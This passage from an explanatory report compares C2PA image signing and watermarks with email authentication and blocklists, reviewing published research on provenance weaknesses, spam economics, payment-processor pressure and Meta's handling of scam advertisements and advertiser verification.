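- The file has no usable manifest, but its watermark leads to a stored one, and the hash in the stored manifest matches the file.

Both routes need an exact match, so the second works only for a picture that has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged. If a website has also shrunk the picture, the watermark still leads to the manifest, but the validator can't distinguish a harmless resize from a dishonest edit. Many pictures in social media feeds will therefore get a low-confidence result at best.

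Fingerprints don't give high confidence, because different images can produce the same code. Young and colleagues would reserve them for investigators who can compare possible matches by eye.

They recommend showing the public only high-confidence results, because a technically accurate result can still mislead. For example, phone software may retouch a photograph with AI without the owner noticing, and a notice that says only "AI" would then discredit a real picture. Someone could also trigger the notice on purpose to discredit a picture. Showing which part of the picture changed would help viewers judge whether the edit matters. Showing only high-confidence results would also leave many AI images without a notice, which would disappoint people who want to see fewer of them.

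OpenAI has added C2PA manifests to its images since 2024, and in May 2026 it began adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface. It also released a preview of a public tool that looks for both. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the image may have lost its marks. At launch the tool recognised only OpenAI's images, so a newspaper checking a suspicious picture would have had to use several companies' tools.

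High confidence also depends on where the signing happens. An AI service signs its images in a data centre, where the company controls the computers and has a strong incentive to protect the key. Photographers sign on their own cameras or laptops, and the owner of an ordinary PC can alter any program on it, including the one that signs. Phones are better protected, and cameras can be too if the maker builds the signing into a secure part of the chip. Real photographs, which benefit most from a signature, are therefore harder to sign securely than AI images.

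In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that carried a valid signature from a phone camera app, even though the app had C2PA's highest security rating (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*). One simpler way to fool a camera is to photograph a fake image on a screen. According to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, Sony has tried to prevent this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional.

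### Revoked certificates and movable dates

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined the C2PA standard, its validators and the programme that certifies products. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They concluded that C2PA achieved neither of its two claimed security goals, which are to reveal tampering with the manifest and to reveal tampering with the protected parts of the file.

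Golaszewski and colleagues' most serious finding is that the C2PA standard doesn't require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. An authority revokes a certificate after someone steals the key or finds a fault in the product. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, since querying the authority about a certificate reveals something about what the validator's user is looking at. The researchers reply that validators could download the whole list of revoked certificates, which reveals much less, but the standard forbids this.

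C2PA lets a signer obtain proof of the certificate's status at the time of signing, so a viewer doesn't have to check it later. A trusted timestamp then shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. This is sensible protection if someone steals the key years later, but it gives no warning if the signing product was faulty from the start, because the certificate was valid when the product signed a fake.

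Golaszewski and colleagues also found that someone could change a signature's timestamp without the validator detecting it. Email hardly has this problem, because a mailbox provider checks a message within seconds of its arrival. People may want to check a photograph years later, and its date is often what is in dispute, as when someone passes off a photograph of an old flood as new.

An image can fail validation as it ages, even if nobody has tampered with it. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. American election records have to last 22 months, which is longer than the time between those two checks. Expired certificates are part of the reason for the failure. According to the specification, however, the manifest of its own example photograph "would remain valid indefinitely".

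Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left location data outside the protected part of the file, which the standard allows so that people can remove private details without breaking the signature. This also lets someone else alter the location, and one certified validator displayed a false one in a test. The same picture was also valid in one validator and invalid in another. The certification programme had not caught this because it relied largely on what companies reported about their own products.

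C2PA has corrected some of these faults. Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, published around the start of 2026, adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.3 lets a manifest include the version of the standard it follows, which should reduce contradictions, and clarifies how validators handle answers about revocation. According to Microsoft's study, certificates can now also reflect how secure the signing device is, although validators don't yet have a common way to show this. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

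The researchers judge C2PA partly against goals of their own, such as protecting every bit of a file, which was never one of C2PA's stated guarantees. But optional revocation undermines its actual guarantees. The researchers call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### What happened to Nikon's certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a fault that let the camera sign pictures it had not taken. Adam Horshack, the photographer who had found the fault, later obtained a valid Nikon signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

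PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon stopped issuing certificates and told customers it would invalidate all existing ones. Honest photographers who had signed their work in those first weeks lost their proof too. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, but his pug image still passed because validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. The image correctly failed when he forced the check.

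The problem lasted well beyond those first weeks. Months after the revocation, which they date to November 2025, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on an AI image as valid, while another certified validator reported it as invalid. Neither tool reported the revocation. Nikon's signing service was still unavailable in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

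A bank whose DKIM key is compromised can delete the public key from the DNS, and forgeries made with the old key soon stop passing DKIM checks, because the receiving server fetches the key from the domain's owner. A C2PA manifest carries its certificate inside the file, so a validator can check it without an internet connection, but an offline check won't detect that the certificate has since been revoked. C2PA could make the revocation check compulsory and still allow offline validation, as long as validators reported when they had not been able to check.

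### Two valid signals that disagree

A manifest and a watermark can contradict each other even when each passes its own check. Nemecek and colleagues signed watermarked AI-generated images with a manifest that recorded an edit in a photo program but didn't mention AI. The manifest passed validation, and a watermark detector still identified the images as AI-generated. Someone who used only the validator would have been misled about where the images came from.

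The researchers used a certificate they had made themselves, so a validator that enforced C2PA's trust list should have flagged the signer as unknown. They argue that a trusted certificate would go through the same checks. This is true mathematically, but a company on the trust list would risk removal if its software regularly failed to disclose the use of AI.

They also say that the standard doesn't oblige signers to disclose AI. C2PA's guidance is stricter than this suggests. It requires every standard manifest to record whether the file was newly created or opened for editing, and newly created content must have a statement of its source type. But a program that opens an existing picture may have no record that AI made it, so a manifest can omit the use of AI even when the signer is honest.

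The remedy is to run both checks and compare the results. Nemecek and colleagues did this with 3,500 images, some with a manifest, some with a watermark, some with both and some with neither. They classified all of them correctly, including 1,500 that had been compressed, cropped or put through the imitation screenshot. A platform could do the same if it had access to each company's watermark detector. The comparison would not catch a deceiver who removed the watermark or used a model that never added one, because the results would not contradict each other.

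### C2PA beside email authentication

| | Email (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) | Images (C2PA) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proved | The domain in the "From:" line | The camera, program or AI service that signed, and the publisher if it adds its own signature |
| Meaning of a missing signature | Grounds for suspicion, now that large providers require authentication | Almost nothing, because nearly all honest images lack one |
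| Who checks | The mailbox provider, for every message | Some platforms, and viewers who go to the trouble of using a validator |
| What breaks in transit | Forwarding breaks SPF, and mailing lists can break DKIM | Resizing, screenshots and changes of format break or remove the manifest |
| Withdrawing a bad key | The owner deletes it from the DNS | The authority revokes the certificate, but validators need not check |
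| Can a brand ask receivers to reject unsigned items in its name? | Yes, with a DMARC policy of "reject" | No counterpart |

The last row matters most to anyone whose face or logo appears in scam advertisements. DMARC depends on every message including a domain, but an unsigned picture of a bank's logo contains nothing that a computer can look up. Software might recognise the logo, but that would be a guess from the pixels, and it would also flag news reports about the bank and customers' complaints.

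A platform could offer its accounts something closer to DMARC. A bank would tell the platform that it signs every image it posts, and the platform would refuse unsigned images from the bank's account. This would stop someone who had stolen the account's password but not the signing key. It would not stop a scammer who opened an account called "Your Bank Alerts", just as DMARC does not stop one who sends email from bank-alerts.example.

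### Fifteen images out of 6,845

Signed photographs are rare even on major news sites, which ought to be among the easiest places to find them because publishers have reputations to protect and use professional equipment. IPTC's survey checks the main image in up to 20 recent articles from each major news site on its list. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that in July 2026, 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 percent, had a manifest. Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. Of the other two, one was invalid because the file had been changed after signing, and the other because its certificate had expired.

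OpenAI had signed six of the 15, and four came from IPTC's own website. Adobe and Canva, which make design software, had signed the rest. None of the signatures came from a camera maker or a news agency. A browser that hid every unsigned image would have removed almost all the photojournalism in the sample and kept the six images signed by OpenAI.

The share of publishers' images that carry a signed manifest is rising. According to IPTC's *Metawatch*, it was 0.54 percent on 1 November 2026, or about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 publishers. IPTC warns that some sites serve different files to its crawler than to readers, and that it can't tell whether a publisher never signed an image or removed the manifest later. Neither problem is likely to hide widespread signing.

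How suspicious a missing signature should make anyone depends on how many honest images have one. If *h* is the signed share of honest images and *d* the signed share of deceptive ones, deceptive images are

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *h*)

times as likely as honest ones to lack a signature. With *h* at 0.5 percent and *d* at zero, the ratio is 1.005, so a missing signature is worthless as evidence. If 95 percent of honest images had signatures, it would be 20. If deceivers then managed to get signatures for half their images, it would fall to 10, which would still be useful. When C2PA asks in its own list of questions whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, its answer is "Maybe". It says the coalition does not want unsigned media to be universally less trusted.

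SPF was in a similar position for years, until Gmail made authentication a condition of delivery. A social network would find it hard to do the same for images. Organisations that send bulk email can ask a technician to change a setting, but most people who post pictures use whatever phone they own, and a network that refused their photographs would lose users. California will require new cameras and phones to offer signing by default from 2028. This will increase the supply of signed images, though people keep old phones for years.

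Publishers could meanwhile stop discarding metadata, which costs much less than buying new cameras. USA Today's image files carried no credits in 2019, but 95 percent of its main images had them in IPTC's latest comparison. Over the four surveys from June to September 2026, however, IPTC found that nine publishers had gone from no metadata to some, while 18 had gone from some to none.

### Where a receiver could insist

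A receiver can demand signed images when it both deals with known people who want something from it and has another way to check those who can't comply. For example, an insurer could ask claimants to photograph the damage with a phone that signs its pictures, and send an assessor to anyone who doesn't.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims with photographs, and 50 are false. If 80 percent of honest customers send signed photographs and no fraudster does, 240 claims arrive unsigned, of which 190 are honest and 50 false. Assessors who inspect only the unsigned claims find fraud in about one in five, compared with one in 20 if they chose claims at random. If half the fraudsters obtain a signature, the assessors find only 25 frauds in 215 inspections, or about one in nine. The other 25 are among 785 signed claims that the insurer may pay without inspection.

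Refusing to pay on unsigned photographs would punish the 190 honest customers, some of whom just own an older phone. A signature also doesn't show whether a dent is new or whether the customer made it deliberately. Within those limits, checking signatures would catch the opportunist who asks a chatbot to add damage to a real photograph.

News organisations are in a stronger position because they buy pictures from a limited number of suppliers and can require signing in their contracts. Several broadcasters have begun to sign what they publish. IPTC reports that France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025. It also reports that, at a summit in Tokyo in October 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism and a Japanese broadcaster said it had used C2PA in production for a year.

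Newsrooms will still need unsigned pictures. The only photograph of a massacre may come from a bystander with a cheap phone, and a rule that excluded it would help the perpetrators. Young and colleagues make a similar point about people who record human rights abuses without access to signing tools. An editor can examine such a picture, call the person who took it and look for other pictures from the same street. Signatures spare editors this work on routine photographs, which leaves more time for the difficult ones.

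Official accounts are a third possibility. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a trial, begun in October 2026, in which the British government signs some of its digital content. It tells the public to check images with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect, which had still accepted a revoked Nikon certificate that spring. Journalists and fact-checkers may do this, but someone who has just seen a fake announcement about a tax refund probably won't. Mailbox providers spared people that effort by checking every message themselves, and platforms would have to do the same for the government's images.

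### Whether the publisher matters more than the camera

C2PA's basic signature identifies a product. Since version 2.0 of the standard (January 2024), the trust list has covered hardware and software but no longer people or organisations. A newspaper can put its own name to a picture by adding a second signature, an "identity assertion". IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) gives the example of a file signed by both a Sony camera and the New York Times. A separate specification, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), explains how someone can prove control of such an identity.

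The publisher's signature is more useful to most readers than the camera's. Few people can judge how well a camera protects its key, but many have an opinion of the New York Times. A publisher can check a photograph before signing it, correct a mistake afterwards and lose readers if it lies. It can also sign photographs from old cameras and illustrations made with AI, so it can sign everything it publishes without waiting for photographers to buy new equipment. And a publisher can build a reputation under its name over time, as an email sender does under its domain.

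Someone still has to decide who may use which name. A certificate for a company called "Your Bank Alerts" could be genuine and still mislead people. IPTC has rules for verifying news publishers, and they work because there are relatively few publishers and other journalists know who they are. Extending this method to every shop and charity that posts pictures would be a much larger job.

Signed provenance seems to influence readers. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* describes an experiment in which 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway each judged six previews of news articles. Those who saw provenance labels found the images more credible and trusted the source more. The participants reflected the audiences of six major news outlets, so the result may not apply to publishers that readers don't know. The effect of labels also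 makes the faults in validators more worrying, because people who believe labels will also believe false ones.

The case for authenticating the publisher rather than the camera is strongest for news, official announcements and celebrity endorsements, where the deceiver uses someone else's name. An insurer usually knows which customer sent the photograph in a claim, so it learns more from a trustworthy record that a camera took the picture, and on what date.

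## Blocking known senders and cutting off their money

Authentication gives a mailbox provider a reliable name for a sender, but the provider has no history with most senders. It can consult a shared blocklist to learn from others who have dealt with them. Blocklists are older than SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They first listed IP addresses, which are hard to fake in an email exchange because the receiving server has to send its replies to the sender's address.

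### From a trap address to a refusal

A typical blocklist works in five steps:

1. The list's operator gathers evidence from users' complaints and from spam traps, which are email addresses that no person uses. Nobody has asked for mail at a trap address, so whatever arrives there is probably spam.
2. The operator adds the sending machine's IP address to the list and publishes the list through the DNS.
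3. When a machine connects to deliver mail, the receiving server reverses the four numbers of its IP address and looks them up under the list's domain. For 192.0.2.1, it would look up 1.2.0.192.blocklist.example.
4. If the DNS returns an entry, the address is on the list. If it finds nothing, the address is not listed.
5. The receiving server refuses mail from a listed address, usually with an error message that names the list, so that an honest sender can ask the operator to remove the address.

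The first such list dates from 1997, and its operator became known as the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). Spamhaus, founded a year later, came to run some of the most widely used lists. Both had influence only because receivers chose to consult their lists and refuse mail, which the email standard allows every server to do. Neither could force a receiver to refuse anything.

By the mid-2000s, blocklists covered most spam. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), Ramachandran and Feamster studied more than 10 million spam messages that arrived at one trap over 18 months. On average, about 80 percent of the spamming addresses were on at least one blocklist. Only about half were listed when spammers briefly took over a block of internet addresses, sent their mail and disappeared.

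Individual lists were less reliable. On one network, SpamCop and Spamhaus each missed roughly 35 percent of the spam, and NJABL, a smaller list, missed 98 percent. Another list, SORBS, flagged 10 percent of legitimate mail. A receiver that combined several lists caught more spam but also repeated each list's mistakes.

Blocklists could add spamming computers very quickly. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compared about 41,000 machines in the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers that took orders from a spammer, with the Composite Blocking List, which held between 4 and 6 million addresses at a time. The list included 81 percent of the machines at some point. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions to send spam, and half of the rest appeared on it within an hour and a half. Over three-quarters of the machines that were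 never listed also never reported delivering a message, so fewer than 5 percent of all the machines both escaped the list and reported delivering spam.

Even so, mail servers accepted about a quarter of the botnet's messages. Some domains accepted almost nothing from a machine once it was listed, while others accepted as much as before. Many small domains seemed to have no effective protection.

### Hijacked computers and fresh domains

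Kanich and colleagues credit blocklists with driving the creation of large botnets, because a newly infected computer had an address with no bad history.

Botnets were vulnerable because the infected computers needed instructions from somewhere. In November 2008, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once, and email users didn't have to do anything. It returned to roughly its old level within months, as the spammers found new hosts and rebuilt their networks.

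Callaghan (2004) reported in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts* that spammers were authenticating their own domains, and that security companies were responding by turning to sender reputation, a score based on a sender's past behaviour. Dave Anderson, the head of the email software company Sendmail, wanted companies to stop deciding what to filter out and start deciding "what to filter in based on who sent it". Scott Chasin of MX Logic pointed out that the industry had no central place to pool its data. In 2005 the FTC also thought authentication was most promising when paired with reputation and accreditation systems.

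Gmail was combining the two by 2006. It kept a score for each authenticated domain, based largely on how often users marked its mail as spam or moved it out of the spam folder. Gmail let through mail from domains with very good scores, kept mail from those with very bad scores out of the inbox, and used content filters for the rest.

Suppose two domains each send 10,000 messages, and users report 10 from the first and 2,000 from the second. Gmail can use the 2,000 reports to protect everyone who gets the second domain's next message, even if some recipients don't recognise the fraud.

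Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, made it easy to replace a domain with a bad score. The FTC complained in 2005 that spammers gave registrars false identities and that registrars failed to take reasonable measures to check them. Providers treated unknown domains with caution, so honest new businesses also had to build their reputations slowly.

### When blocking makes spam unprofitable

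Imperfect blocking is enough if it makes spam unprofitable. To find out how much spam earned, Kanich and colleagues secretly joined the Storm botnet in 2008 and changed the links in some of its messages, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammer's website. The copy returned an error at the checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

Over 26 days, they followed 347.6 million messages advertising an online pharmacy:

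| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server | 82.7 million (estimate) | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Spammers usually worked on commission for the pharmacy, at 40 to 50 percent. At 50 percent, a million messages accepted by mail servers earned the spammer about $16.50. If *a* is the share of messages that servers accept and *c* is the cost of sending a million, the profit on each million sent is

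$16.50 × *a* − *c*.

Spammers could hire someone to send their messages for just under $80 per million. At that price, this campaign would have lost money even if servers had accepted every message. Kanich and colleagues concluded that the botnet's owners were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves, at a much lower cost.

Suppose their cost was $2 per million messages, a figure chosen only for illustration. With 23.8 percent of messages accepted, they earned $3.93 per million and kept $1.93. If better blocking reduced the accepted share to 18 percent, they would keep 97 cents and have to send twice as many messages to make the same profit. At 12 percent they would break even, and below that, sending more would increase their loss.

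This may be why spam volumes kept rising while defences improved. Moderate blocking encourages spammers to send more, and only blocking that makes spam unprofitable gives them a reason to stop. But 28 sales are too few to measure a rate precisely, and Kanich and colleagues strongly warned other researchers against applying their figures to other campaigns.

Investment fraud with AI images has very different economics from spam. Which? (2025), the British consumer organisation, cites research by Fenimore Harper into a campaign on Meta's platforms that used deepfakes of the prime minister, Keir Starmer. The advertisers spent more than £21,000 on over 250 advertisements in a month. That is far more than spam costs, but one victim who lost £21,000 would have paid for nearly all of it. Blocking even nine in ten of those advertisements might still leave the campaign profitable. A seller of counterfeit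 handbags who advertises with AI-generated photographs makes much less from each customer, so blocking could make that business unprofitable sooner.

### Three banks

To make a sale, a spammer needs a way to take the customer's money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced what else a sale depended on. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, identified the shops behind them and placed over 100 orders for drugs, counterfeit software and imitation luxury goods.

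One of their examples began on 27 October 2010, when a botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a domain registered in Russia nine days earlier. A machine in China handled the domain's DNS entries, and another in Brazil hosted the shop. The payment page came from Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan took the money. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

A defender could try to break this chain at any point, but most of the links were easy to replace. Domains cost under $1 each in bulk, and spammers could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of infected computers. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40 percent of the advertised domains, but a spammer could easily switch to another. Banks were the exception, with just three handling the payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

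To accept Visa or Mastercard, a shop needs a merchant account at a bank in the card network. Opening one took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such risky customers. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months, many of the sellers had changed banks, but almost all had moved to banks already in the study, and only one new bank appeared.

Brand owners and card networks soon tested the idea. An investigator for a software company bought a counterfeit copy, noted which bank took the payment and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank or ultimately expel it. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 groups of sellers over two years and found that a merchant account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The seller could also lose money the bank was holding back to cover refunds, often 10 percent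 of revenue from the previous three to six months.

The researchers then looked at what happened after a seller stopped using an account. Where nobody had complained, the next purchase went through the same bank 36 percent of the time. After a complaint, this fell to about 10 percent, and 69 percent of sellers reappeared at a different bank. The share with no further successful sales was similar, at 18 percent without a complaint and 21 percent with one.

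Complaints therefore mostly forced sellers to move. The exception was counterfeit software, where sales stopped after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. These numbers are small, but sellers' messages support them. One seller wrote on a Russian forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning the trade in counterfeit software. McCoy and colleagues attribute this success to the software companies' persistence in pursuing every new account that any seller opened. Drug companies had been less thorough in a larger and more profitable market.

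To keep investigators out, some surviving sellers phoned new customers to check their orders, and others asked for a photograph of a driving licence. One pharmacy protected its bank account this way but turned away most of its customers, and a person who advertised for it complained that only about 10 percent of orders were now going through.

Pressure on banks should work similarly against fake shops that use AI-generated product photographs, since shoppers expect to pay by card. It is less suited to investment fraud, where victims often pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. Banks can still delay a suspicious transfer or close the account that receives it, but a cryptocurrency payment may involve no bank to pressure.

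### What a scammer has to replace

A blocklist for images would have to cover the accounts that post them as well as the images themselves. Platforms can match new uploads against the fingerprints of known scam images, but this does little against a scammer who generates new images for every advertisement.

In 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed test advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that promised a return of 10 percent a week. Meta's advertising system suggested ten new versions, some showing AI-generated people of different ethnicities. Horwitz declined them. He describes the test in one of the articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

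The best thing to block is whatever takes the offender longest to replace:

| What the defender blocks | What a replacement costs the offender |
|---|---|
| An AI-generated image | Seconds, and almost no money |
| A web domain | Minutes, and under $1 in bulk (Levchenko and colleagues) |
| An infected computer | Between half a cent and 20 cents, depending on the country (Levchenko and colleagues) |
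| An advertising account rented through an agency | Hours, and $30 or less plus commission (Reuters) |
| A merchant account at a bank | Days or weeks, plus any money the bank keeps (McCoy and colleagues) |

Platforms can raise some of these costs. Google (2015) studied how criminals registered accounts in bulk and used what it learned to make Google accounts 30 to 40 percent more expensive on the black market. That increase could matter to a spammer with thin margins, but it would make little difference to an investment fraudster who takes thousands of pounds from each victim.

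Shared lists could still help if platforms, banks and phone companies pooled the web addresses, phone numbers and payment details that appear in scams. A fraudster with a hundred different pictures may send all the victims to one website. But platforms would have to follow each link to its destination, because spammers have long advertised disposable domains that redirect visitors to a more permanent one.

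Scammers can also exploit someone else's reputation by taking over their account. In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and posted a picture of a fake employment badge with the recruiter's face on it, announcing a new qualification in cryptocurrency. A former colleague, Mike Lavery, trusted the account and lost C$40,000. The recruiter estimated that friends had sent Meta over 100 reports before it took the account offline, and at least four other military colleagues had lost money by then.

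This is the same trick as sending spam from an infected home computer, except that an inbox provider would probably have acted sooner. User reports can build a reputation system only if someone acts on them. Reuters reported that in 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent.

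### Who pays for a scam and who profits

Spam costs a mailbox provider money and brings it no benefit. Levine (2005), in *FTC says CAN SPAM is working. Are they kidding?*, calls filtering a major "tax" on any mail provider. A provider saves money by blocking more spam earlier.

A platform that rejects a scam advertisement gives up the fee. According to internal documents reported by Reuters, Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of the company's revenue that year, or $16 billion. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

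Andy Stone, a spokesperson for Meta, called the 10 percent figure "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate advertisements. Stone said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025, and that neither users nor legitimate advertisers wanted such content. Meta does have an incentive to remove scams, since people who distrust every advertisement are worth less to advertisers, but it collects the fee for a scam advertisement immediately, while trust declines gradually.

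Meta banned advertisers only if its systems estimated at least a 95 percent chance that they were fraudsters. If 1,000 advertisers each had a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, about 900 of them would be fraudsters, but all 1,000 could continue to advertise.

A threshold of 95 percent makes sense if banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. More generally, if wrongly banning an honest advertiser does *k* times as much harm as leaving a fraudster alone, the platform should ban anyone whose probability of fraud exceeds

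*k* / (*k* + 1).

If banning an honest advertiser and keeping a fraudulent one were equally harmful, the threshold for a ban would be a 50 percent probability of fraud. A platform that counts only its own revenue will set the threshold too high, because it loses money when it bans an honest advertiser, while the public bears most of the cost of a fraud.

Advertisers below the threshold could still face a penalty. Meta sells advertising space by auction, and it made suspected fraudsters pay more to win. In the spam example, this raises *c*, the cost of reaching people. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue after the change. The penalty should deter sellers with thin margins, but the most profitable frauds can keep running, and Meta earns more from each one.

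In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or about $135 million, according to a document that Reuters saw. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some large advertisers collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

Meta's experience in China suggests it could do more against scams when it chose to. About 19 percent of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams and other banned content in 2024. A special team cut that share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had returned to about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams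 everywhere.

The team's success was temporary, like that of the McColo shutdown, because the offenders came back once the pressure stopped. However, the carriers that disconnected McColo did not have an $18 billion Chinese advertising business to consider.

Fines had not changed Meta's financial incentives by then. The company expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from those with the greatest legal risk, such as those impersonating a public figure or a well-known brand. Liability for victims' losses would be more serious, since Meta's staff calculated that proposals to impose it in Europe and Britain could cost the company as much as $9.3 billion.

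### Advertiser verification in Taiwan

Under universal advertiser verification, a platform checks the identity of everyone who pays for an advertisement, so a banned fraudster can't just open another account under an invented name. Google announced such a policy in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers. Meta has checked political advertisers since 2018, and by late 2025 it said that 70 percent of its revenue came from advertisers it considered verified.

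The remaining advertisers include many of the worst. In 2022 Meta found that 70 percent of its newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. But it estimated that verifying everyone would cost about $2 billion, and that losing some advertisers would reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent, or $7.9 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Its staff thought they could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks, but Reuters reports that the company decided to do so only where the law required it.

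After a rise in investment scams, Taiwan's government ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to all advertisers. Meta's staff understood that each unverified scam advertisement could bring a fine of $180,000. They calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply.

Estimates of the results differ widely. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29 percent. Taiwan's digital ministry said its stricter rules had reduced investment scam advertisements by 96 percent and those impersonating someone by 94 percent.

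Meta and the ministry both had an interest in the results, but their figures don't necessarily conflict. Meta's measures the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry's covers a year in which Taiwan also scanned advertisements with its own AI system, opened a website for public reports and fined Meta about $590,000. The ministry also counted the kinds of scam it had targeted most. Verification alone probably caused a fall closer to Meta's figure, and the larger fall may show the combined effect of verification, reporting, scanning and fines.

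Verifying every advertiser would still leave plenty of fraud. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that compares totals, verified advertisers produced a third of it. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside other tools.

Scammers who could not advertise in Taiwan also kept advertising elsewhere. Advertisers often choose several countries at once, and when Meta's system could not show an ad in Taiwan, it showed the ad more often in the other countries. Meta's staff noted that both the revenue and the harm moved. One country's rule can therefore protect its own people partly by shifting harm to people elsewhere. Gmail's authentication rules had no such side effect, because they applied to bulk mail sent to any personal Gmail account in the world.

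Meta avoided a similar requirement in Japan. Regulators there were checking for scams by searching Meta's public ad library, so its staff ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent results. As Stone pointed out, this removed real scams. But it also made the platform look cleaner to regulators than it was for ordinary users, and Japan did not make verification compulsory. To find out whether a platform is improving, a government needs a sample the platform can't predict.

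### Rented accounts and forged documents

A check is useful only if it covers the person behind the advertisement. In China, Meta sells most advertising through 11 large agencies, which let smaller agencies use their accounts. Horwitz told three smaller agencies that his test advertisements would break Meta's rules. All three agreed to help for $30 or less and a share of the spending, and took payment in cryptocurrency. More than 20,000 people saw the advertisements in a week.

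Some of those accounts had special protection. Meta normally removes a suspicious advertisement at once, but one from a protected agency account stays up until a person reviews it, which can take days. This protection is meant to prevent mistakes. Mailbox providers' lists of approved marketers had the same purpose, but the providers removed marketers who drew too many complaints. Meta's staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million of banned advertising in a month, most of it from protected accounts. They decided against punishing the agencies responsible because "the revenue impact is too high".

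AI images can also defeat identity checks. A consultancy that Meta hired found that Chinese advertisers were using AI to produce fake documents in case Meta asked for proof of identity. A platform that accepts a photograph of a passport, like an insurer that accepts a photograph of a dent, may be looking at a generated image. The platform needs to compare the document with an official register, or confirm that the payment comes from a bank account in the same name.

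Some of Singapore's rules go further and require facial recognition to stop scammers from impersonating public figures, the people they imitate most often. This is the closest thing to a DMARC policy for faces, since a platform can hold back an advertisement that shows a minister until it knows who is paying for it. As with logos, matching faces will also stop some honest advertisements, such as one for a newspaper with the minister on its front page.

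### Wrongful listing and the cost of a name

Blocking by reputation can punish people for what others did. If a family's computer is infected, receivers may all reject the family's email, and the next customer to get the same IP address may be blocked too. Some receivers blocked all 256 addresses in a range after finding spammers there, which also cut off many legitimate mail servers. Blocklists also contain errors. Kanich and colleagues found that addresses were typically added to and removed from the Composite Blocking List five times in under two weeks, mostly because of what looked like maintenance faults.

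A mail server's operator learns of a refusal within seconds and can usually see which list caused it. An advertiser or small shop that loses its account also needs to know which rule it supposedly broke and who can correct a mistake. This matters more as platforms and banks share their lists more widely, because one false entry could make a shop lose both its advertising and its ability to take payments on the same day.

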